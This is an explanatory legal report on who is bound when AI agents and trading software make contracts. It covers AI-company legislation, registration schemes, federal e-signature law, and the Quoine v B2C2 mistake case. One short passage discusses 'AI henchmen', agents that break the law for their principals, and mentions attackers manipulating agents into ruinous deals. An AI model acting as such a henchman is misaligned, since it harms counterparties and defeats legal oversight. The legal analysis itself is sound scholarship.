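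The phrase "non-human corporations" overstates what the Argentine bill does. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill still requires a human legal representative, and a human promoter (the person who sets the company up) with unlimited liability. An unpaid supplier could then pursue the promoter's own savings, which makes the plan look much like the view that the user is always bound. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Argentina, nella riforma Milei società gestite dall’AI con responsabilità limitata* (2026) describes these companies as having limited liability. Both accounts could be right if the bill protects the investors but not the promoter.

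Marval also notes that registries and enforcement authorities could not issue rules restricting what the bill allows. An Argentine registrar who thought automated companies were underfunded probably could not demand more capital. In ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), experts interviewed by the news agency EFE call the plan a leap into the void that would make the country a laboratory of artificial impunity. The plan was still a bill when they spoke in late September. Another bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also provides for automated companies, though its title refers to human responsibility.

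### Whether software has a will of its own

UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law states, at paragraph 61, that automated systems have no independent will or legal personality. That rules out treating the program as a party, but not an A-corp or an AIC, because in both the company makes the contract through the software. A court applying Article 7 of the Model Law could name the AIC as the person using the system and reach the same result.

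The paragraph is a stronger objection to the broader claim that the AI agent should be liable with no company around it. A statute could declare a program a legal person, but courts would again have to work out which of eighteen copies was that person and what it owned.

The practical versions of the fourth view are therefore more like the first than they seem. The agent's user is still bound, but that user is a new company with limited funds. Whether suppliers should accept this depends mostly on how much money the company has.

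### How much the owner can lose

Suppose the manufacturer forms an AIC to do its purchasing and puts in $5,000. The AIC orders the 10,000 valves, the price falls to $8, and the AIC owes the supplier $30,000. If the supplier can reach only the AIC's assets, it recovers $5,000, leaving $25,000 unpaid. If the manufacturer had used the same agent directly, it would have owed the full $30,000 on the strict view. Forming the AIC therefore saves the manufacturer $25,000 while still letting it buy overnight without staff.

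Supporters reply that the law can require enough capital. The Delaware draft requires an AIC's assets to exceed its debts plus a minimum amount. The owner must make up any shortfall, and creditors can enforce that duty. The AIC may not pay out profits if doing so would leave it short. If the minimum were $5,000, an AIC that owed the supplier $30,000 would need more than $35,000 in assets, so the supplier could make the manufacturer put in another $30,000 and then collect in full.

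On that reading, the liability shield gives the owner very little protection, since a company that can't pay its debts is by definition short of capital. But section 81-303 also provides that an owner isn't liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the owner. A court would have to decide which provision prevails. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the shield fails where the owner "fails to capitalize the company", a reading that favours the supplier.

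American courts can also hold the owner of an ordinary company liable for its debts if the owner has used it as a mere instrument and left it without funds. The draft would rule out liability on that ground if the AIC was adequately capitalised "at the time" of the act in question. If an AIC with $5,000 places an order for $110,000, it probably fails that test immediately after the order, but perhaps not immediately before. The owner loses its protection in any case if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it let the AIC do business that it should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

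These protections depend on the owner's finances. An applicant for the sandbox must be a Delaware entity, so the manufacturer could place a second limited company between itself and the AIC. The draft requires proof that the owner is adequately funded when it applies, but it doesn't require anyone higher in the ownership chain to add funds later. The supplier would find the owner's finances hard to check, because documents filed with the sandbox's officials are exempt from the state's public records law.

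The draft doesn't give a figure for the minimum capital either. The Secretary of State would choose it and chair the committee that admits applicants, and most of the committee's decisions could not be appealed. She is also promoting the AIC with Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. Suppliers would have to trust that the figure is high enough, which it may be.

Insurance is optional in the draft, and the section that permits it is mainly about the owner's liability, not unpaid bills. Compulsory cover would help people injured by an AIC more than the supplier, since liability policies don't usually pay for goods that a customer ordered and then refused. The supplier could buy trade credit insurance, which covers customers who fail to pay, but then the supplier would be paying to insure a risk created by the manufacturer's choice of software.

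Unlike accident victims, contract creditors can choose whom to deal with. The letters "AIC" in the buyer's name and the required disclosures would warn a supplier before it sold anything, if a person or a well-designed ordering system noticed them. The supplier could then ask for a deposit, charge more, or refuse to ship 10,000 valves until the manufacturer guaranteed the order, which would make the manufacturer liable for the $30,000.

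## The view that courts should enforce only when conditions are met

On the fifth view, selective non-enforcement, courts would enforce a contract formed by an AI agent only if it met conditions set by the legislature, such as the agent being listed on a public register. Firms could still legally use AI agents for any purchase without meeting those conditions, and the state would not intervene if both sides kept their promises. If one side backed out, though, the other couldn't use the courts to collect.

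Suppose the condition is registration, and the manufacturer never registered the agent that ordered 10,000 valves. The manufacturer refuses delivery, the supplier sues for $30,000, and the judge dismisses the claim. The supplier loses $20,000 on its stock, just as it would if contracts needed human assent. Under this policy, however, registering the agent would have let the manufacturer make a binding deal while everyone was asleep. The result is unfair because the manufacturer failed to register the agent and the supplier bore the loss. Most of the work in designing the policy goes into avoiding such results.

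### Compared with bans, licences and lawsuits

A ban on AI agents would need inspectors who could tell when an agent was placing an order. Shops often can't tell when an agent uses their ordinary web pages. A ban would also stop useful orders along with bad ones.

Licensing would require an official to approve each agent before anyone used it. In *Law-Following AI*, an article arguing that AI agents should obey the law by design, O'Keefe et al. (2025) favour such approval mainly for agents in sensitive government roles. They are unsure about requiring it for private firms, because a badly designed scheme could hold back innovation and intrude on personal liberty. The official would also need a test that predicts how an agent will behave, and the result may no longer apply if the agent's maker replaces the underlying model a month later.

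Lawsuits for damages need no approval, but someone has to prove what happened. O'Keefe et al. point out that lawless behaviour by an AI agent may be hard to detect, that its part in causing the harm may be hard to prove, and that the company responsible may have no money.

Non-enforcement requires much less information. A judge has to decide only whether a deal met the condition, and only if somebody sues. The parties bring the evidence. It also does not matter whether the defendant can pay, because the court is declining to make an order.

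| Tool | What the state must know | Who bears the cost | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Where people are using agents | Everyone who would have used one well | Easy to repeal, but the business may have moved elsewhere |
| Licensing | How an agent will behave | Applicants and the officials who test agents | Awkward once firms have paid for licences |
| Damages | Who caused a loss, and how large it was | The losing side and its insurer | Slow where judges made the rules case by case |
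| Non-enforcement | Whether a disputed deal met the condition | Whoever holds the loss when a deal fails, and firms that run checks | Easy for future deals, harder for past ones |

The policy is weak because it affects only people who expect to need a court. Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *Deterring Unenforceable Terms* that refusing to enforce a term does little to keep it out of contracts. Few contracts reach court, and most people assume that whatever they signed binds them, so an employee with an unenforceable non-compete clause may still turn down a better job. The firm that drafted the clause risks nothing, because a court will at most refuse to enforce it. Wilf-Townsend would therefore penalise firms that put clearly unenforceable terms in mass contracts. A manufacturer with a lawyer would soon learn that it needn't pay for the valves, but someone whose shopping agent signed them up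 for a $300 subscription probably wouldn't learn that they could refuse to pay.

### Where courts already refuse

American courts already decline to enforce some agreements between willing adults. RVCC's textbook chapter *Legality* quotes section 178 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, under which a promise is unenforceable if legislation makes it so or if a public policy against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. LibreTexts' *Bargains Made Illegal by Common Law* lists what judges weigh when public policy is at issue. The factors in favour of enforcement are the parties' expectations, what the losing side would forfeit, and any public interest in holding people to the deal. The factors against it are the strength of the policy, whether refusing enforcement would further that policy, how serious and deliberate the misconduct was, and how directly it relates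 to the promise.

If the supplier sued over the valves today, this balancing would clearly favour enforcement. There is no policy against unregistered agents for a judge to apply, the supplier did nothing wrong, and it would forfeit $20,000 if the court refused to enforce the contract. Nearly every state also has a statute under which two programs can make a contract. A judge who refused on grounds of public policy would be inventing the policy, so selective non-enforcement needs legislation.

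Legislation can require people to get a licence, register or meet a similar condition. Under section 181 of the same *Restatement*, a court may refuse to enforce a promise to pay someone who hasn't done so if the requirement protects the public. If the requirement only raises revenue, the promise stands.

The District of Columbia Court of Appeals' *Cevern, Inc. v. Ferbish* (1995) is a strict example. By 24 August 1990 Cevern, a building contractor, had met every requirement for a home improvement licence except paying the fee. It signed a contract with homeowners on 27 August, took $7,000 in advance on 31 August, and paid the fee and got its licence on 5 September. The homeowners later paid another $7,000. Cevern sued for a balance of $10,295.61 and lost, and the trial judge ordered it to return the $14,000 it had received.

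Two of the three appeal judges upheld that result. They reasoned that a qualified contractor can get a licence easily, and that any exception would tempt unqualified contractors. The third judge saw no consumer interest that justified the forfeiture and would have let Cevern bring its claim, at least for the value of its work.

The majority's argument fits a condition that is easy to meet. If registering an agent took ten minutes, a rule without exceptions would persuade most firms to do it. But Cevern had broken a regulation against taking advance payments without a licence, and the court was refusing to help a lawbreaker. Using an unregistered agent breaks no law under selective non-enforcement, so a court would have much less reason to be as harsh.

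AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract* suggests that an AI agent that negotiates and drafts a supply contract may already be practising law without a licence, and that a court would probably throw the contract out. That seems unlikely for the valve order, since stating a price and a quantity takes no legal skill.

Writing requirements, such as the one for sales of land, are a closer model because they ban nothing. For goods worth $500 or more, the Uniform Commercial Code requires a written record signed by the party being held to the deal. Only the party that didn't sign can use the missing signature as a defence. *Statutes For The Protection Of The Parties*, part of an old contracts treatise on Chest of Books, explains how these rules differ from those on illegal contracts. A party that carries out an unwritten agreement can usually get redress from the other. Under the modern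 Code, that redress covers only the goods the buyer has paid for or accepted. A manufacturer that had accepted 1,000 valves under a larger unwritten order would owe for those and could refuse the rest.

Company law provides another model. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, on which many states base their statutes, an out-of-state company that does business without registering can't sue in the state's courts until it registers. Its contracts remain valid, and it can defend itself if sued. Unlike Cevern, it can fix the problem by registering and paying a penalty.

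### What scholars have proposed

Several scholars would require AI agents to be registered, but none of them proposes that courts refuse to enforce the contracts of unregistered ones. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield comes closest to proposing this. Her *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) describes one register for the most advanced AI models and another for agents. Under the scheme for models, which she first proposed with two colleagues in 2023, commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered. She compares these buyers to employers, who must check that a new recruit may legally work in the country.

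Hadfield argues that the law should require a public record of who is responsible for each AI agent, just as a company must give the state an address for legal papers. If people dealing with an agent also had a legal duty to check its registration, the register could work as an "off-switch", because officials could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the rules and other firms would stop dealing with it. Her proposal would penalize firms that fail to check, but she doesn't discuss what happens to contracts those firms have already made.

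In their essay, Hadfield and colleagues describe a lighter scheme in which an agent would carry an identifier that a third-party registry could trace to a responsible person, much as the authorities can trace a licence plate. Checking it would be optional, and a counterparty could look more closely when more money was at stake. The scheme would be easy to start because it would need no new legislation, but a supplier in a hurry would have no legal reason to check the identifier.

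Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, prefers rewards. He proposes three tiers of registration:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration records attributes of the agent and gives its user legal protections.
- Full registration adds a surety bond, money that stands behind the agent's obligations, and a contract that both people and software can read and that sets out how to settle disputes.

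Limited liability is the main incentive to join. Courts could take it away from users who abused the arrangement, as they sometimes do with company owners. Werbach expects the scheme to spread without government mandates, because insurers could use the information in the register to set premiums. The third tier is the useful one for the valve supplier, because a $30,000 bond would pay its whole claim, whereas with only an identifier it would just know whom to sue.

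In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose that AI agents be registered before they can take part in the economy. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), every agent whose actions have real consequences would have an entry tying it to an identified person or company and to the documents that define its authority. Other firms' systems would refuse to deal with an agent that could not show a valid credential. The paper compares this to the registration of companies, vehicles and ships, which doesn't prevent every harm but identifies someone to answer for it.

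The refusal in AULA happens in software, before anyone has made a contract. If the valve supplier had adopted the system, the software would have rejected an unregistered agent's order at 3 a.m., and the supplier would have bought nothing. Courts would matter only when the software failed or a firm hadn't installed it. Blycha and colleagues regard this early refusal as an advantage over Werbach's scheme, which deals with an agent's departure from its registered function only after it happens. They accept that the benefit grows with the share of agents on the register. A supplier that turned away unregistered customers in the first year might lose a good deal of business.

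*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) suggests a statutory list for the European Union of transactions that no agent may conclude, or that need extra safeguards. The list could include sales of a firm's core assets, changes to its corporate structure, and commitments above a set value, such as €1 million. Hacker and Holweg mainly worry that an attacker might manipulate an agent into a ruinous deal. German commercial law already sets a similar limit for people, since even an employee with general authority to act for a business may not sell the whole enterprise.

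The $110,000 valve order would fall well short of that example. Hacker and Holweg also argue that a contract should not fail merely because nobody reviewed it, so below the threshold the manufacturer would owe the money unless the counterparty acted in bad faith or should have seen that the agent was exceeding its authority. To make the limits of an agent's authority easier to see, they would have firms publish them as a coloured grade for people and a matching signal for software. Air Canada's chatbot, for instance, could have shown that it was authorised to sell tickets but not to grant discounts.

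*Law-Following AI* makes the other proposal in a short passage on nullification. A person can cancel a contract that the other side tricked them into, and O'Keefe et al. suggest extending this rule to "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for their principals. If such an agent induced a person to make a disadvantageous contract, that person could cancel it. This is much narrower than refusing to enforce AI-made contracts in general, because it covers only contracts induced by lawless agents, and those contracts stand unless the person cancels them. O'Keefe et al. say only that such a contract "could be voidable".

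The manufacturer couldn't use that rule to escape the valve order, because its own agent made the mistake and the supplier didn't trick anyone. If the supplier's agent had lied to a human buyer about a coming shortage, the rule might apply, but the ordinary law of misrepresentation would probably give the buyer the same right.

### Designing the rule

Nobody in this literature has drafted a full rule that a judge could apply to the valves, but the parts of one exist. A reasonable rule has to settle what the condition is, who loses if it isn't met, and what happens to money already paid.

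Registration would have done little for the parties in the valve dispute, since the supplier already knew who the customer was. It would help more when an agent's owner has disappeared, because suppliers would have had a name to check before they shipped. So requiring registration is a good way to make agents traceable, but it wouldn't catch many mistakes.

Human confirmation would have caught this error. Suppose a court would enforce an agent's order above $25,000 only if someone at the buying company had confirmed it. The supplier's system would have requested confirmation at 3 a.m. and waited. At eight, somebody at the manufacturer would have noticed the extra zero and cancelled the order. The supplier would not have bought the valves, so it would not have lost money on them when the market fell.

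This delays an order by five hours and takes some human attention, a small burden for a $110,000 order but an absurd one for a box of pens. An agent could also avoid the threshold by splitting the $110,000 order into ten orders of $11,000, so the rule would have to add up orders over a week or so. On Forter's figures, a threshold of $1,000 would stop one agent order in 25, and a buyer who has to approve dozens of orders a day soon stops reading them.

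A third possible condition is that the firm using the agent keeps a log of its instructions and actions. The log would show that the manufacturer had asked for 1,000. But a supplier can't see whether its customer is keeping one, and if a missing log made the contract unenforceable, the manufacturer could escape the contract by deleting the log. The requirement works better if a manufacturer without a log instead loses the right to argue that its agent exceeded its instructions.

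Supporters of this view must also decide whether failing a condition makes a contract void or affects only one side. If the valve order were void for lack of registration, either side could back out whenever the price moved against it, and the manufacturer would have a good reason never to register. The supplier would also have no standing if the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the other creditors would have reason to point out the defect.

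A better rule would bar only the firm that stayed off the register from suing. If the price fell, the supplier could still collect its $30,000. If the price rose to $14 and the supplier kept the valves, the manufacturer couldn't claim the $30,000 it would have saved. The manufacturer would therefore lose by staying off the register whichever way the price moved.

That leaves the supplier with no reason to check the register, and Hadfield's off-switch depends on people checking. So a supplier that knew it was dealing with an agent and skipped the check, which takes a second, should lose its $10,000 profit and recover only its reliance losses, here $20,000. If both sides were at fault, neither should profit from the deal, and whichever backed out would pay only what the other had lost by relying on it.

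This approach has a loophole. If the price rose to $14, a supplier that hadn't checked could back out, pay the manufacturer little or nothing, and resell the valves for $40,000 more than it paid. If the price fell, it would break even. Some suppliers might therefore come to prefer unregistered customers. Hadfield suggests penalties for buyers of AI models who fail to check, and these would mostly close the loophole if a legislature applied them here.

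A shop that sees only an ordinary customer on its web page has nothing to check and should keep its full rights. Otherwise an agent could hide that it was an agent, and its user could use the shop's ignorance against the shop.

The question is harder when one side has already paid. Suppose both firms were at fault and the manufacturer had paid a $33,000 deposit. Under the rule in Cevern's case, the supplier would return all of it and still lose $20,000 on the valves. If the court left the money where it was, as courts often do with illegal contracts, the supplier would finish $13,000 ahead. Sellers would then demand payment in advance, and the condition would not protect buyers who had paid. The fairest solution is to deduct the supplier's reliance loss and return the rest, so the supplier keeps $20,000, repays $13,000 and breaks even.

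Existing law already leans this way. Core2Learn's *Legality* explains that courts allow restitution to a party that was excusably ignorant, was less to blame than the other party, or would otherwise suffer a forfeiture out of proportion to the harm to public policy. But a statute should spell out the deduction, because judges have disagreed sharply about such cases, as they did over Cevern's $14,000.

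Revoking an agent's registration should affect only the contracts it makes afterward. If a procurement agent made 12,000 contracts over a weekend and officials revoked its registration on Sunday night, retroactive to Friday, hundreds of suppliers that had done everything right would lose their claims. Late registration, however, should let a firm sue on earlier contracts, as out-of-state companies can when they register late. The firm should have to pay a penalty, because otherwise it would register only when it had a lawsuit to bring.

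### What federal law allows

A state that passed such a statute would have to account for E-SIGN's rule against rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part. The act covers sales of goods, including the valves. Section 7002, as printed in the U.S. Code (2011), lets a state depart from the federal rules in only two ways. It can adopt UETA in the form approved in 1999, or it can set "alternative procedures or requirements" for electronic records and signatures. Those must be consistent with E-SIGN, refer to it by name, and not favour a specific technology. A state needs neither exception if its condition doesn't conflict with the federal rules.

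A registration requirement has a fair chance of avoiding the conflict. If a court enforces a registered agent's order but rejects an unregistered agent's, the use of an electronic agent can't be the sole reason for the rejection, because both orders involved one. The U.S. Code also preserves state requirements about people's rights and obligations, other than requirements that contracts be written, signed or on paper. The argument against registration is that it burdens only electronic agents, since human buyers wouldn't have to register. A cheap register that anyone could join within minutes would probably survive that objection. One that took six months to join or rejected most applicants would in effect ban agents, and a court would probably treat it as a ban.

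An otherwise sound register could fail because of the technology a state chose for it. Werbach would build his register on a blockchain and post the bonds by smart contract, a program that moves money automatically. A state that enforced only contracts authenticated in that way would give that technology the special status that section 7002 forbids. So would a statute that named AULA's protocols, although Blycha and colleagues say a conventional register would be enough. A statute should therefore specify what a register must prove and leave the method open. The ban on favouring a technology doesn't apply to a state's own purchasing, so a state could have its buying agents refuse any counterparty without a particular credential. *Law-Following AI* contains a similar idea.

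States would also need to change their laws, since UETA lets two agents form a contract that nobody has reviewed. A legislature can add conditions to its version of UETA, but the altered statute may lose the protection that section 7002 gives the 1999 text.

The log condition has some support in E-SIGN. Where a statute requires a contract in writing, E-SIGN lets a court refuse to give effect to an electronic record that the parties can't keep and accurately reproduce. This rule covers the order and its terms but doesn't clearly cover the agent's instructions and intermediate steps, so a state that required records of those would have to argue that it was regulating evidence, not the form of the contract.

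Human confirmation would have saved the valves, but it is the condition most open to challenge. *The Load Bearing Word*, a newsletter from the software company TinyFish, quotes the federal definition of an electronic agent as a system that acts "without review or action by an individual at the time". A rule against enforcing orders that no individual reviewed would therefore reject them for the feature that defines an electronic agent. Calling the confirmation a signature wouldn't help, because although the definitions in OpenJurist require a "person" to adopt an electronic signature, that word includes corporations, which can act through software.

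A state could try to get round this by requiring a named individual to confirm every large order, including those that people place. The rule would treat agents and human buyers alike, but it would burden thousands of firms that have never used an agent. Or the state could use E-SIGN's proviso on attribution and declare that a large order isn't attributable to the buyer until an individual confirms it. That fits the act's wording, but a judge could easily see it as a way of evading the act.

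In America, some of the bans on delegating acts to an agent would hold up better than others. E-SIGN doesn't apply to wills, adoption, divorce, or most of the Uniform Commercial Code outside sales and leases, so a state could require a human decision there. Selling substantially all of a company's assets generally already requires votes by its directors and shareholders, whoever negotiates the price, and E-SIGN doesn't change that. A limit based only on value, such as €1 million, would face the same objection as a requirement of human confirmation.

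The safest way to get human confirmation into American law is to let each firm choose its own limit and record it in the register. The manufacturer would enter $12,000, and a supplier could check the register, much as a payment network checks a mandate, to learn only whether an order was within the limit. A supplier that accepted the $110,000 order after learning that it was over the limit could hold the manufacturer to at most the 1,000 valves it wanted. A court would not enforce the order for the other 9,000 because it exceeded a limit the supplier could have checked, a ground that E-SIGN leaves open. Congress could also settle the matter by adding a sentence to section 7001(h) that allows states to require confirmation above a stated sum.

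## Who pays when an algorithm makes a mistake

Conditions on enforcement would stop only some bad orders. If an order that met every condition still turned out wrong, the manufacturer's remaining defence would be that it was a mistake. Contract law's old rule for mistakes by one side, known as unilateral mistake, depends mostly on what the other side knew, so it is hard to apply if the other side was an unattended program.

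### When a mistake excuses a person

Under the objective test, people normally have to keep bargains they made by mistake. The main exception is for mistakes the other side could see.

In *Hartog v Colin and Shields*, decided in London in 1939, the sellers offered Argentine hare skins at a price per pound when they meant per piece. About three skins weighed a pound, so the written price was roughly a third of the intended price. The buyer accepted and sued when the sellers refused to deliver. He lost because he had "snapped up" an offer that he could not reasonably have thought the sellers meant, since the earlier negotiations and trade custom had both been by the piece.

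Singapore's Court of Appeal applied the same idea to a website in 2005. According to *Unilateral Mistake at Common Law and in Equity*, a case note, an employee of the retailer Digilandmall accidentally uploaded a training template, and a laser printer that cost S$3,854 went on sale for S$66. Before the company noticed, 784 people had ordered more than 4,000 printers. Six buyers, who had ordered 1,606 printers between them, sued for delivery and lost because the court found that each had known the price was wrong.

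Singapore law has two versions of the rule on mistake. If the other side actually knew of a mistake about a basic term, such as the price, the contract is void, and choosing not to find out counts as knowing. If the other side only ought to have known, the contract is voidable, but the mistaken party must also prove sharp practice by the other side. The second version comes from equity, the branch of English-based law that softens strict rules when they would cause injustice.

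Under the stricter version, the mistake has to be about the terms of the contract, and a wrong belief about the background isn't enough. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats, thinking they were old. The farmer could hold him to the sale even if he knew the trainer thought the oats were old, as long as he did not realise that the trainer also thought the contract required old oats.

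American law is more generous to the mistaken party. Under section 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a party can cancel if it was wrong about a basic assumption behind the contract and the error made the exchange materially worse for it. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, which roughly means shockingly unfair. Under section 154, a party loses this right if it bears the risk of the mistake. It bears the risk if the contract says so, if it knew its information was limited and went ahead anyway, or if the court finds it reasonable to assign it the risk.

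An American party can sometimes escape a contract even though the other side did not suspect a mistake. LexPlug's *Donovan v. RRL Corp. II* summarizes a 2001 decision of the Supreme Court of California in which a newspaper's errors led a car dealer to advertise a Jaguar for $25,995 when it meant to ask about $37,995. The court let the dealer cancel the sale because the dealer had made the mistake in good faith, it did not bear the risk, and a loss of about a third of the intended price was enough to make enforcement unconscionable.

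Courts still apply the English rule to very large sums. *Fridge Camera Buyer Can't Use Contract Mix-Up To Win £100M* (Austin, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a London judge refused to let an appliance company use a clear error in a supply contract to win more than £100 million from a Chinese manufacturer. That dispute was about refrigerator cameras, and the report does not mention AI. The leading case on mistakes by software is older and comes from Singapore.

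### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin and Ethereum. One customer, the English trading firm B2C2, used software that needed almost no human attention. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the trouble began on 13 April 2017, when Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update one of its own programs to match.

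That program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place standing offers to buy and sell, so that customers always had someone to trade with. Quoine accounted for about 98% of such trades on its exchange. Without the update, the program could no longer read outside prices, and it stopped placing ETH orders against Bitcoin. No error message appeared because error messages were turned off. Over the next six days, customers used up the remaining orders.

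B2C2's software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, foresaw that there might be too few orders for this, so he gave it a fallback price to keep it running. After trying a very high number and then 50 BTC, he settled on selling ETH at 10 BTC each. The market price of ETH in April 2017 was about 0.04 BTC.

On the night of 19 April, B2C2's software ran out of orders to read and offered ETH at the fallback price. Two other customers, the firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ETH from Quoine. With so few orders left, Quoine's software calculated that they might be unable to repay and automatically bought ETH for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades they paid about 3,092.5 BTC for 309.25 ETH, which was worth about 12.4 BTC at the market rate. Pulsar had only about 13.5 BTC in its account.

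At 6.15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled all 13 trades that day, although its own terms made filled orders irreversible, and B2C2 sued. Quoine had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it hadn't told customers about the notice clearly enough to make it part of the contract. Quoine's main defence was that Pulsar and Tomita had bought by mistake.

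### Why the trades stood

The trial judge and four of the five appeal judges rejected that defence. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the four, held that the programs had made contracts even though neither side knew of them at the time.

Pulsar and Tomita had believed that they were buying at about the market price, which the trial judge treated as a mistake about a term. The majority disagreed, because both sides' programs had set the price by working as designed. In its view, the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would not break down. That put them in the same position as the trainer with his oats, so they could not use the stricter version of the rule.

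The distinction between a mistake about the price and a mistake about the background is hard to defend from the buyer's side, because the customer pays the same absurd price either way. If a fault had changed 0.04 to 10 while a customer's order was on its way to the exchange, the mistake would have been about the price. The actual fault left the exchange short of orders, so the mistake was about the background.

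The majority also considered knowledge, in case the more lenient rule on mistake covered wrong assumptions too. No person at B2C2 knew about the trades when the programs made them, so the majority could not usefully ask what B2C2 knew at that moment. But B2C2's software was deterministic, so every price it quoted followed from a choice Boonen had made. The majority therefore asked what Boonen had known.

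The majority considered what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the programs made the contracts. They did not want to excuse a programmer who suspected nothing at first but later learned that the other side's system was failing and left the program running to profit from it.

Boonen's knowledge would have counted against B2C2 if he had set the price knowing that only a mistaken party would accept it, and had meant to take advantage. The trial judge found that he had not. Boonen mainly wanted to protect his firm if something extraordinary happened in the market, and he thought it unlikely that anybody would buy at 10 BTC. He didn't learn of Quoine's fault until after the trades. The email didn't matter because it showed only what he thought the next morning.

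Elsewhere in the judgment, the majority suggested it might be enough that a programmer ought to have foreseen that a mistake might arise and designed the program to exploit it. That is easier to prove than knowledge that only a mistaken party would accept. A future claimant will rely on this wording, but it would not have helped Quoine, because Boonen had not designed his program to exploit anyone.

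Quoine instead asked the court to imagine that the parties had met on a trading floor that night, and to consider whether they would have made the deal. The majority called this wholly artificial because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a final chance to review the terms. That reasoning is convincing for an exchange whose rules make trades irreversible, but less so for two firms that have never agreed on any rules for their software.

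### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that the mistake was not about a term of the contract, so he relied on equity. He asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have thought the trades resulted from anything but a gross and unintended error. B2C2's own email showed that none could have.

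Under the test Lord Mance proposed in his dissent in Quoine v B2C2, a court does not have to reconstruct what a programmer was thinking a year earlier. He thought the majority's approach was the artificial one, because it left out market conditions on the night of the trades, which a court would normally look at first. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and he did not think that people who use them accept every result, however absurd.

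The dissenting judge did not think Quoine's carelessness should prevent relief, because the same question would have arisen if a mouse had eaten the cable and nobody had been at fault. He also rejected the argument that Quoine could have dealt with the problem in its terms, since the law helps victims of misrepresentation and duress even though they could have written terms to deal with those too. Relief in equity makes a contract voidable, not void, so a court could still protect someone who had innocently bought the Bitcoin from B2C2. This mattered in practice because B2C2's software had sold slightly under a third of it on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

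The weakness of Lord Mance's test is that most errors are not 250-fold. A price 30% below the market might come from a mistake, a clearance sale or a desperate seller. His high bar protects most contracts, but it also means the test would help only when a mistake is the only possible explanation for the price.

The test also depends on what the imagined trader knows. If the trader could see the mistaken party's private instructions, every error would be obvious. Lord Mance seems to have had in mind a trader who knew only what the market showed, and the test makes sense only on that reading.

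### What the critics said

Low and Mik (2019), in *Unpicking a Fin(e)tech Mess*, criticized the trial ruling before the appeal judges decided. They objected that no programmer can know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. They also thought the ruling would protect anyone who trades through software from the law on mistake, because someone who doesn't know that a contract exists can't know that the other side made it in error.

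The majority answered that a programmer needs to foresee only the type of mistake, not the details, and that anything learned before the contract also counts. This answers the point about Nostradamus, but not the larger complaint, which Low and Mik illustrated by reversing the roles in the printer case. In their version, the six buyers use programs told to buy any laser printer under S$500. A person at Digilandmall makes the same error, and the programs order 1,606 printers at S$66 each. The people who wrote the instruction were looking for bargains and had no particular error in mind. Under the majority's rule, the company would probably have to deliver, although it would have won against buyers who placed the same orders by hand.

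*Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) surveys the later criticism. Alexander Loke defends the majority, arguing that limiting the rule to mistakes about terms fits the objective theory of contract. Harsimar Dhanoa thinks the judges were wrong to separate the programmer from the firm. Dhanoa sees the programmer as more like the firm's lawyer and argues that a court should ask what the firm itself knew when it chose to run the software, particularly if it bought the software off the shelf.

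Before either judgment, Ooi (2018) proposed a simpler rule in *Contracts Formed by Software*. The firm that uses the software should be responsible for what it does, unless the other side knows of the mistake. This rule gives a clear result when the other side is a person, but when it is another program, someone still has to decide what counts as knowing. In *Rethinking mistake in the age of algorithms*, Ooi and Soh (2020) concede that knowledge may be impossible to prove for some kinds of software, and suggest that Lord Mance's approach may be the workable one.

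### When nobody chose the price

The majority's rule on knowledge covers only deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

Tan (2022), in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, examines this gap for neural networks that keep adjusting themselves after release, so that the same input may later produce a different answer. Tan counts a network that stops learning after training as deterministic, at least in theory. Most language models stop learning after training, although the software that runs them usually adds some randomness to their answers.

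The majority's reasoning depends on a person having decided in advance what the software would do in the situation that arose. Boonen's knowledge mattered because he had chosen the figure of 10 BTC. Nobody chooses the figures that a language model produces, so the reasoning would not fit an AI agent even if the model produced the same figures every time.

Suppose the valve supplier also sells pumps, and its pricing agent lists a $400 pump at $4. At 2 a.m. the manufacturer's agent, instructed to restock pumps when the price is good, buys 500. The manufacturer gets $200,000 worth of pumps for $2,000. The engineers who trained its agent's model work for an AI company, know nothing about pumps and aren't parties to the sale. The employee who typed the instruction weeks ago didn't anticipate a $4 price.

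A court that followed *Quoine* could consider what that employee knew, since the majority also mentioned "the person running the algorithm". It would find the employee innocent, and the supplier would lose. The result would be different if the instruction had been to look for listings that seemed to be errors. That would amount to designing an agent to exploit mistakes, and because the instruction would be in plain English, it would be much easier to prove than the motive behind a line of code.

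The Model Law's drafters considered a rule under which a court would infer a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which the party used it. UNCITRAL's guide (2025) explains that they dropped the idea because legal systems assess states of mind in so many different ways, and that they left the matter to judges.

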